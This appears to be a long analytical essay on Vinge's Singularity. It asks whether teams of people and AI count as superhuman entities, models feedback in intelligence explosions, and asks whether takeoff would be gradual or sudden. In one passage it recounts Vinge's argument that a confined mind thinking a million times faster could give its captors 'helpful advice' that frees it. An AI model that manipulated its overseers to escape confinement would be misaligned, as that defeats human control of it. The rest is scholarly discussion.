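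## When does a group of people and machines count as one superhuman entity?

Levent Alpöge and Claude, who together proved the Riemann hypothesis, could be a mathematician with an extraordinary tool, an AI with a helpful adviser, or a single thinker with two parts. They are a combined entity, meaning a group of people and machines that counts as one thinker, only in the third case. Vinge's network and interface routes to the Singularity require a combined entity that is also superhuman.

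People who argue about such entities often use different standards. Some ask what the group can do that a person can't, or that other groups can't. Others ask how fast or how well it thinks, or whether it is one agent. Three cases help compare these standards: Vinge's expert with an isolated 1993 workstation, a large company such as Boeing, and a research team with the AI of 2026, such as Alpöge and Claude.

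### Doing what no individual can

Groups often exceed individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives everyday examples: ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than anyone who works there. The therapists add only quantity, and although the hospital adds range, its heart surgery is still no better than its best heart surgeon's.

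All three cases meet this standard. The expert with a workstation could multiply two 500-digit numbers in a moment. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. Alpöge and Claude produced their proof together. But two therapists also meet the standard, as does anyone with pencil and paper.

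Damien Sullivan nevertheless built a serious argument on it in September 1998, during a debate about Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. If so, companies were already making things too complex for one person to understand, and he was willing to call those companies superintelligences. He pictured the Western economy as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and wishes through language, writing and prices. Large structures such as the Moon programme form in it and dissolve when people stop paying for them. In his view, the people in this economy are much like people elsewhere but better organised.

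Sullivan expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives but change little above the human level. Companies make stupid decisions when their chief executive is stupid or has the wrong data. Linked brains might not make the same mistakes, but he saw no guarantee that they would be sane and rational, since even one person often says things they did not mean.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar observation that year but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that groups already understand things none of their members do and manage systems too complex for any one person. Vinge had suggested that without superhuman minds, progress might stall because designs would become too complicated. Hanson replied that the limits of individuals need not stop humanity as a whole, an argument that doesn't require groups to be minds.

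Sullivan's argument does require that, and the 747 is weak evidence for it. No engineer has time to understand the whole aircraft, but each part has an engineer who understands it. Only an idea that nobody could understand at all would require a mind beyond ours. Sullivan also conceded that the consciousness in a company is not superhuman. A human chief executive makes the decisions, with the help of a superhuman amount of work by others.

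Other writers have treated companies as minds of a sort. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thought a robot takeover very unlikely, but argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the planet with people. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared superintelligent AI with capitalism, because both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent AIs are both "non-human optimizers", but put evolution in the same class because it favours whatever reproduces best. Evolution doesn't think, so a company isn't necessarily superintelligent just because it is a non-human optimizer.

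The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998), defining a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. It may consist of many networked computers. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, he wrote, because they "are not intellects" and because they do many things worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

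### Doing what no ordinary group can

Bostrom was more willing to count groups as superintelligent in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Collective superintelligence* gives the book's definition: a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every current cognitive system in many very general domains. Boeing is a current cognitive system, so it can't qualify unless it far outperforms every other organisation.

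"Current" here means the early twenty-first century. Bostrom accepted that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by Ice Age standards. This makes the term awkward. If every laboratory gets the same AI by 2028, a team that was superhuman in 2026 becomes ordinary without losing any ability.

A fixed standard, such as the best that any group managed before modern AI, avoids this problem. The expert with a workstation would not count as superhuman, because a few experts with a good library could do as well on most written tests. A large company without modern AI would not count either, because such companies helped set the standard.

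Alpöge and Claude pass in mathematics. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, publishing their results and building on each other's work, which made them about as strong a group as has ever worked on a problem. Other mathematicians might still have found a proof by 2100, and one proof is little evidence of ability in the "many very general domains" in Bostrom's definition.

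### Speed

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human but faster. He introduced it to explain why people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine. In his example, you are confined to your house with limited contact with the outside, and your captors think a million times more slowly than you. A year of your thinking takes about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge argued that over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

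Bostrom calls this speed superintelligence, and companies don't have it. According to *Are corporations superintelligent*, a company will never write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move, however many people work together. Suppose a project would take one engineer 100 months, and 10 of those months are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Ten engineers would need at least 10 + 90/10 = 19 months, and a thousand would need slightly more than 10. One engineer who did everything a hundred times faster would finish in one month.

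Organisations often look slow beside their own members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but any thinking the company as a whole did about theft went into its procedures, perhaps months or years earlier.

A similar calculation shows how much a workstation could speed up an expert. Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time on preparation. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he would still have needed the other 15 per cent, so he would have worked at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. That would be a large improvement for a scientist, but far less than a millionfold speedup.

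A 2026 team can do better because the AI also does much of the reasoning. If people still do 1 per cent of the work at their old pace, the team can be at most a hundred times as fast as before. To get faster than that, it has to give people an even smaller share of the work. A team that became a million times faster in this way would in practice be an AI occasionally checked by a person. Great speed is therefore a better argument for the AI route to the Singularity than for intelligence amplification (IA).

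### Quality

Vinge thought that considering speed alone missed the most important possibility. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. A dog that thought very fast would still not do algebra, though he thought a cleverly rewired dog might be different. He called the corresponding step above humans "strong superhumanity" and admitted it was hard to say what it would be like. Bostrom's term is "quality superintelligence", the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all.

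Groups seem to gain little in quality from their size. Arbital, an online encyclopedia largely by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. The company could find its best player and perhaps play slightly better than that person, but it would probably lose to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the Internet. *Are corporations superintelligent* adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

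These examples fit the experiments in which groups solving matrix puzzles roughly matched their best member, but they are not conclusive. Voting is a poor way to find a brilliant move that only a few people see, so Kasparov's win is better evidence about voting than about groups in general. Nobody has tried the experiment with the physicists, and Einstein relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann for some of the mathematics.

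The dog comparison may be misleading. Hanson argued that animals can't understand us because they lack abstract thought and general language. Humans already have both, so a person could learn a great deal about a more capable mind from a good explanation. Sullivan made the same point by comparing machines. Two computers may differ greatly in speed and memory, but any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch, and he saw no reason to believe in a similar gap above humans.

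Their objection works against the claim that strongly superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but less well against Bostrom's definition, which concerns what people can do in practice. Many students can follow a proof they would never have found. If an AI regularly had ideas that no human would have in a lifetime, it would be superior in quality even if it could explain each of them.

Neither the expert with a workstation nor the large company shows this kind of superiority. The 2026 team is harder to judge. AI found the main ideas for the minimum-spanning-tree method, but three people could then verify and simplify them, which no dog could do with a human proof. The results of that autumn show that AI can surpass human mathematicians at discovery, but they don't yet show a mind as superior to humans as humans are to dogs.

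A company without this quality, such as an AI laboratory staffed by ordinary human minds, could still build something that has it. Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first creating another system. Speed, collective and quality superintelligence differ in their direct abilities, but each could eventually lead to the others.

### Strange intelligence

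The dog example assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with dogs below humans and room for something above. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

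Suppose Boeing scores 10 for designing aircraft and 1 for conversation, while a clever person scores 2 and 9. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If aircraft design gets 60 per cent of the weight, Boeing leads 6.4 to 4.8, and if conversation gets 60 per cent, the person leads 6.2 to 4.6. Boeing's abilities are the same each time, so whether it is more intelligent than a person depends on the choice of weights.

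Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An absurd mistake therefore doesn't prove that an AI lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that it has broad abilities. The point about test scores applies to Vinge's remark about maxing out any written test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote about AI, but companies are strange in much the same way. According to Arbital, companies can design superb aircraft but often plan their strategy worse than their smartest employee would.

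However, comparing two minds doesn't always require a single scale. If one mind does better at everything, it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Bostrom's 1998 definition comes close to this standard by requiring superiority in practically every field. Such an entity may never exist, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely. But if it did exist, their argument would be no reason to deny that it was superhuman. The argument is strongest in mixed cases, which include all three considered here.

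### Is the tool part of the thinker?

Boeing's engineers and their computers may together outperform any person, but they aren't necessarily one thinker. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto had a belief about where the museum was even before he opened the notebook. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily, trusts what it says without checking, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

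On this view, the owner of Engelbart's pocket dictionary has in a sense gained a larger vocabulary, if they trust the device and always have it at hand. A workstation that stayed on a desk would qualify less easily than a notebook, although a scientist who used it all day and trusted its arithmetic could fairly argue that the arithmetic qualifies.

An AI that proposes proofs fits the conditions badly. An expert who checks everything it says is treating it as a colleague, not as a memory. Accepting everything automatically would bring the expert closer to Otto, but the expert would then add nothing to the answers. So checking the AI's work helps a team catch its mistakes but makes it harder to describe the AI as part of the expert's own mind.

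Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa deny that even the notebook is part of Otto's mind. They argue that a tool can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, an extended mind need not be superhuman, since the notebook only lets Otto do what Inga already does from memory.

### Bandwidth and the edge of the self

Vinge hinted at another way to draw the boundary when he imagined future ethics with "rules for distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". Bandwidth is the amount of information that a link can carry each second. Two people talking exchange far less information than the parts of a brain do, which may be one reason why the two people seem so clearly separate. Vinge expected strongly superhuman entities to vary their bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink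 to suit the problem. The number of minds might then change over time.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that speech carries about 39 bits per second. The optic-nerve link that Vinge considered would carry about 25,000 times as much. A mathematician who types questions to an AI and reads its replies exchanges information at a rate closer to that of speech, while the parts of the AI exchange it far faster. On the bandwidth rule, Alpöge and Claude are two thinkers, and so are the expert and the workstation. A company's employees also count as separate thinkers, because they mostly communicate by talking and writing.

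Bandwidth alone can't determine whether a group counts as one entity. Someone watching a film takes in far more information than they would from a conversation, but the viewer and the television remain separate. The information presumably has to flow both ways and affect what each side thinks next. Vinge also didn't say how much bandwidth would be enough.

His more practical proposal needed no new connections to the brain. He wanted designers of office networks to treat a working group as a "combination organism" and to invent something like rules of order for it. Software might keep a meeting focused, separate people's expertise from their egos and make shared data easy to access. The group would only have to be more effective than its members, a much lower standard than strong superhumanity.

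### When a group has a view of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent without its members' minds merging. An agent needs beliefs about the world, goals, and the ability to act on both. A group can have all of these, and its beliefs may differ from those of most of its members.

| | Is the method sound? | Are the data clean? | Does the result hold? |
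|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher B | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views contradict each other, even though each researcher's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method that treats all members alike and all questions alike, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every set of views the members might hold. The team can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the method and the data and letting the conclusion follow. It then announces that the result holds, although two of its three members think it doesn't, so the conclusion is the team's own and not just the majority opinion.

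Many companies qualify as agents on this account. They have records, aims and procedures for settling what they think, all of which remain when staff leave. But they are rather loosely integrated. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company out of fear of personal legal trouble. Companies' legal status does not settle the matter. According to *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026), legal systems extend personhood partly for instrumental reasons, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, which apply whether or not a company has anything like a mind.

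The expert is the only agent when working with a workstation, because the workstation has no aims or opinions to combine with theirs. A 2026 team could become a group agent if its members, human and artificial, had a settled way to resolve disagreements and acted on the outcome. If the person decides after hearing the AI's advice, as in most of the experiments on synergy, the team is a human agent with an adviser.

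A village council can be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense without being superhuman. A superhuman combined entity would need both the unity of a group agent and superior ability.

### Has a singularity already happened?

The table shows whether each of the three cases meets each criterion, and whether a singularity would already have happened if meeting that criterion were enough.

| Criterion | Expert with a 1993 workstation | Large company | Research team with 2026 AI | Singularity already? |
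|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what no individual can | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in prehistory |
| Does what no group could before modern AI | No | No | In mathematics | In a few fields, in 2026 |
| Thinks much faster than a person | Only in calculation and look-up | No | Yes, where the AI does nearly all the work | Partly, and mainly through AI |
| Thinks better in kind | No | No | Not clearly | No |
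| Acts as one agent | Yes, but the agent is the expert | Often, loosely | Only with a way to settle disagreements | Not from this alone |

Sullivan used the most generous criterion and so concluded that, as far as superhuman beings and achievements go, the Singularity has already happened, or we are in it, thanks to language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought a gentle version of it, the Metaman scenario, had happened centuries ago. If the entity must also be a single agent, the date moves to whenever people first formed lasting organisations, which is still long before computers.

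Sullivan noticed that other definitions of the Singularity give other dates. If it is the point beyond which a science-fiction writer can't imagine stories, a future in which human minds merged into shared thinking would qualify, even if national output rose only modestly. Companies wouldn't qualify, since novelists write about them easily.

None of the three cases comes close to Bostrom's 1998 standard, because none is a single intellect that surpasses the best humans in practically every field. Comparing them with groups from before modern AI gives the most interesting result, because it sets 2026 apart from everything earlier, though so far only in some fields.

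These disagreements are largely about words, but Vinge cared about superhuman minds because he expected them to create still better ones, and that helps in choosing between the criteria. Companies can do little to improve themselves in this way, as Arbital argues, because they consist almost entirely of people and can't redesign human brains. Intel comes closer. Ramez Naam, quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, calls it a self-improving superintelligence because its engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers. Yet the engineers' brains stay as they were. In a 2026 research team, by contrast, people can redesign the machines that do much of the thinking, and those machines can help them do it.

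## Do better computers and networks make progress speed up?

Engineers at companies like Intel use computers to design better computers. This feedback leads to an explosion only if each gain in ability speeds up the work more than it makes the next gain harder.

### A simple model of feedback

One equation covers the main possibilities:

dI/dt = kI^r

I is the problem-solving ability of a team of people and machines, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. When ability doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 for r = 0.5, 2 for r = 1 and 4 for r = 2. If r = 0, there is no feedback and ability grows at a constant rate.

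The table shows what happens if ability starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Strength of feedback | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| r = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| r = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Infinite |

If r = 1, ability grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. With r = 0.5, growth falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to under 7 per cent by year ten. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and ability reaches infinity in a finite time.

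That date can be far away. With r = 1.1, it comes after 100 years. After ten years, ability is only 2.87, hardly more than the 2.72 for r = 1. A runaway process can therefore look like ordinary growth for decades.

Mathematicians call the infinite point a singularity, but in a talk, Vinge (2005) described his Singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) similarly treats the infinite point in the equations as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then.

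### Infinity in four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an extreme version of the feedback argument in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs running on the computers then take over from the human engineers. After one doubling, the AIs do two years' work in one year, so the next doubling takes a year. The following doublings take six months, then three months, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published much the same calculation in 1985.

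Each doubling halves the time needed for the next, as in the table with r = 2. There, ability takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and the times add up to ten years.

Hanson's first objection was that computer power does not equal smartness. A designer who thinks twice as fast finishes sooner but doesn't necessarily have better ideas. Yudkowsky (1998) later explained in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he thought the illustration was too pessimistic because it left out gains in intelligence, as opposed to speed, and he expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after the first AI with abilities beyond a human's.

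Another problem with the sum, Ord points out, is that every trip round the loop takes time. Someone has to design, build and start using each new machine before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that ability can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

If no doubling in Yudkowsky's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed multiplies by 4,096 every year. So a minimum doubling time rules out a mathematical singularity, but progress can still be fast.

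A month would be very short for developing a new kind of chip. Ord estimates that replacing the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips would take decades. Improving how developers train an AI model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops also continue to produce improvements.

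### Better engineers, harder designs

Hanson's best-known objection, from 1998, was that computers and communication tools had been making engineers much more able for decades, yet Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) had not accelerated. The engineers' design problems had become harder as their tools improved.

He also explained why the explosion argument seems so convincing. People imagine an engineer whose task is to become 1 per cent smarter, and they assume that the task stays equally hard each time. If it does, each repetition takes less time than the last and r is 2. But if every 1 per cent gain makes the next one 1 per cent harder, the added difficulty cancels out the added ability, the engineer improves at a steady 1 per cent a month or a year, and r is 1. If every gain makes the next one 2 per cent harder, r falls to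 0.

A general version of this rule is

r = 1 + boost − difficulty

The boost is the percentage by which research speeds up when ability rises by 1 per cent, and the difficulty is the percentage by which the next gain becomes harder. Ord derives a formula of the same form from a standard model of economic growth. Growth runs away only if the boost is larger than the difficulty. Hanson's point about Moore's law is that the boost apparently wasn't larger than the difficulty for engineers with computers.

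Hanson also cited the rise in IQ scores. In many countries, average scores rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. He noted that the world had learned better ways to think and teach, but scores had risen steadily instead of accelerating.

The steady rise in IQ scores is weaker evidence than Moore's law, because IQ scores are ranks and a steady rise in them could hide an accelerating rise in ability. The feedback was also very indirect, since a generation with higher scores might run slightly better schools but could not redesign its own brains.

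### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) quantifies Hanson's observation about chips. It estimates that the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Their data on chips run from 1971 to 2014. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. (This assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they get in each other's way, r is somewhere between 0.8 and 1.)

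These researchers had better computers every year, and the figure already includes any help the computers gave them. It is therefore a fairly direct estimate of r for intelligence amplification (IA) in chip design, and it is below 1. Moore's law continued at a steady pace because companies kept hiring. However, chip density is not the same as problem-solving ability, and r could differ in other fields.

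Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown more slowly.

Other economists dispute the explanation. Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth in output, but a good idea raises output only if someone adopts it. A new seed variety does not raise yields if farmers never buy it. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted patents instead. Across all American firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. So did patents that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones,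 a sign that they had introduced something new. However, the part of firms' sales growth not explained by their patents and other measured characteristics fell.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing roughly doubled between the 1970s and 2018. Firms also spent more on research, whereas managers should have noticed and cut back if research in private firms were becoming 8 to 10 per cent less productive every year, as Bloom and colleagues had estimated. Ando and colleagues also found that innovations now become obsolete faster because rivals replace them sooner. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979, soon faced more than 18 competitors and lost its lead after Lotus released a better design in 1983. A firm's high return on research can therefore come partly at its rivals' expense.

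The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable agreement about what the data show. Ando and colleagues also accept that research becomes less productive in some narrow fields, citing the number of transistors on a chip. That is the field where computers most directly help to make better computers.

A runaway process also requires more than the patent results show. Any rise in ideas per dollar as the stock of ideas grows puts r above 0, but r exceeds 1 only if ideas per dollar rise faster than the stock. Asterisk estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that patents per dollar have risen about 50 per cent since 1977. Over roughly the same period, the serial numbers of American patents rose from 4 million to 10 million. If ideas per dollar grew 1.5-fold while the stock grew 2.5-fold, r is only about 0.4.

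This is a crude estimate, since patent counts depend on the law and on firms' habits as well as on ideas. According to Asterisk, breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. If the stock of breakthrough patents grew less than threefold, the same calculation would give an r above 1. Fort and colleagues warn that patents represent only some ideas. Their results are a good reason to doubt that research is in general decline, but they don't show that it is speeding itself up.

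### What networks add

Networks speed up research mainly by letting more people work on a problem and use each other's findings, but both effects have limits.

More researchers usually bring less than proportional gains, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Fort and colleagues found that firms that spent 10 per cent more on research got about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s. Better communication may be part of the reason, but the study did not test this.

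Hanson argued more generally in 1998 that a tool that lets people finish their calculations sooner gives the economy a one-time jump, and he saw no reason why growth should be faster afterwards. Connecting researchers to a network seems to have a similar effect. A chemist who can suddenly reach every colleague in the world gains a great deal, but only once. After everyone with something to contribute is online, a faster connection adds little.

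The number of people matters so much because of the difficulty term. In the growth model Ord starts from, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so a constant research workforce can't sustain even exponential growth, let alone an explosion. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too. A network can make up for slower population growth for a while by bringing in people who were previously cut off from research, but it can't add to the population.

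A network can do better if its growth makes each member more productive. Ord considers a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as it grows, because they have more colleagues to learn from. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the population, and new ideas don't become harder to find, growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. The research must also enlarge its own workforce, which is much easier with software than with people.

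### Vinge's logarithmic rule

In the 2005 talk, Vinge repeated his half-joking rule that software improves only with the logarithm of its hardware. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware makes a program 10 units better, a millionfold improvement makes it 20 units better and a billionfold improvement 30. Hardware that doubles in power every two years takes about twenty years to improve a thousandfold, so under the rule, exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in software, at 10 units every twenty years.

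Vinge listed some symptoms to look for if the rule were true:

- Large software projects would fail.
- Demand for hardware would not keep up with Moore's law.
- Software would not be good enough to support radical research on new hardware.

The last of these would break the feedback loop directly. He imagined a future in which programmers would have to dig like archaeologists through "legacy software" built up over thousands of years.

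Computer chess looks like good evidence for the rule. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and someone rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent. A blog post from Princeton's centre for information technology policy shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years, although hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially.

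But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so 1,000 points multiply them by more than 300. The same chess programs therefore made linear progress in rating points and exponential progress in odds. The better measure depends on what one wants from a chess program, and people who use one to find slightly better moves may well prefer the Elo scale.

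Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, discusses a similar view under the name "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more effort for each further step, so millions of copies of a genius like John von Neumann might achieve only logarithmically more than one. As evidence against this, he notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step had required exponentially more work from natural selection, the later one should have been much slower. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and brains may have improved under different constraints from software.

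Vinge's rule would still allow some feedback. Suppose that better software speeds up hardware research in full proportion, so that software twice as effective makes hardware double twice as often. Because software gains a fixed number of units with each doubling of hardware, it would also improve twice as fast. Software would therefore grow exponentially (r = 1) if progress did not get harder, and r would fall below 1 if it did. If the rule is true, neither IA nor AI can run away by improving hardware alone.

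### The work that people still do

The pace of the people also limits IA, and would have capped Licklider's own speed-up at about 6.7 times. If people must do a fifth of the work in a research project at their usual speed, the project will still take a fifth of its original time even if computers do the rest instantly, so it can go at most five times faster.

This cap weakens the feedback long before the project reaches it. At first, making the computers 1 per cent faster speeds up the project by 0.8 per cent, because computing takes four-fifths of the time. As the computers get faster, that share shrinks, and so does the boost from improving them further. The table assumes a difficulty of 0.2, meaning that each 1 per cent gain in computer speed makes the next one 0.2 per cent harder.

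| Computers' part goes faster by | Whole project goes faster by | Boost | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no change) | 1 time | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 16 times | 4 times | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Any number, however large | 5 times at most | 0 | 0.80 |

The project's r starts well above 1 but drops to 1 when the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. At that point they are improving, in percentage terms, about 2.3 times as fast as at first. After that their rate of improvement declines, although they keep getting better. Someone who measured r only at the start might predict an explosion.

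Assuming a difficulty of 0.2 also favors IA. In chip research, difficulty exceeded the boost by about 0.2, so the difficulty itself must have been above 0.2 if computers helped the engineers at all. A higher difficulty would make r drop below 1 sooner.

In practice, the bottleneck is not a fixed fifth. People can reorganise their work so that they do less of it, and a company can hire more people, as chip companies did. Some delays also have nothing to do with people. A clinical trial takes months however clever the researchers are, so replacing them with AI would not remove that delay.

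### What IA would need to run away

For IA alone to run away, r would have to stay above 1 while people still did part of the work. Once computers are fast enough, improving them further gives almost no boost, and r is 1 minus the difficulty. r can then exceed 1 only if the difficulty is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. This may happen for a time in a young field, where one new method opens up many problems. The data on chips and crops suggest that in mature fields each discovery makes the next one harder.

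The other possibility is that the human part speeds up too. Yudkowsky observes that people reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. Vinge's more ambitious routes (close links between brains and computers, or biological improvements to the intellect) would change that. So IA could in principle keep accelerating, but probably not through better workstations and networks, because it would have to keep improving the people themselves.

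An AI can also remove the limit by taking over the human part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper from September 2026, describes how each advance in software speeds up more of the process as AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks. If people's share falls from a fifth to a twentieth, the cap rises from five times to twenty. If the share falls to zero, the cap disappears and the boost can stay close to 1. With the difficulty of 0.2 from the table, r would then be about 1.8.

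Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion driven by AI. If each doubling of ability needs 14 per cent more research than the last but also doubles the amount of research that machines can do, their research capacity grows much faster than the amount of research needed. This increase in difficulty, which holds IA back, would barely slow the machines, as long as they have enough experiments, factories and new chips.

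Measuring r in a real laboratory would help, but it would not settle the question. Ord shows that, unless one already knows the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a later explosion, because the outcome depends on how r behaves at levels of ability that nobody has reached yet. Even growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after would not prove that an explosion is coming, because if that pattern continued, ability would rise faster than any exponential but still be finite on every date. Progress could be hard to manage even without an explosion. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

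## Would the change be gradual or sudden?

We can't tell how long the change to superhuman intelligence would take just from knowing whether progress feeds on itself, because runaway growth can look ordinary for decades and progress can become very fast without running away. Vinge returned to this question several times between 1993 and 2010. He came to think that intelligence amplification (IA) might be gradual, but he never became confident that the Singularity as a whole would be.

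### What Vinge expected

In 1993, Vinge wrote that the Singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, and he could only guess at the world "a month or two (or a day or two) after that".

Vinge compared how quickly different processes can test an idea. Natural selection tests a new design by whether the animals that have it survive. People can imagine the result first, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Computers would simulate results faster still, so he expected another jump of the same kind.

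Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and saw two problems. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but progress hardly sped up. One possible reply is that computers still did only a tiny part of the world's thinking in 1998, so their speed could not yet matter much. Even if that is right, we still don't know how fast progress would be once they did more.

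Vinge's own answers that month were less certain than the 1993 paper. He still expected a "superfast" transition, but hoped for a soft takeoff, which he said would be "ever so much safer". On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, while admitting that it was foolish to bet. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, gave this order, from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff, driven by huge numbers of small networked devices.
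2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. IA, tied with the Metaman scenario.

In his 1993 book *Metaman*, Gregory Stock described people and their machines as growing together into a single global organism. Vinge expected this organism's takeoff to be very gentle. He agreed that intelligence amplification (IA) might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened. It might also "sneak up on us", because it could come out of research that seemed irrelevant to the public.

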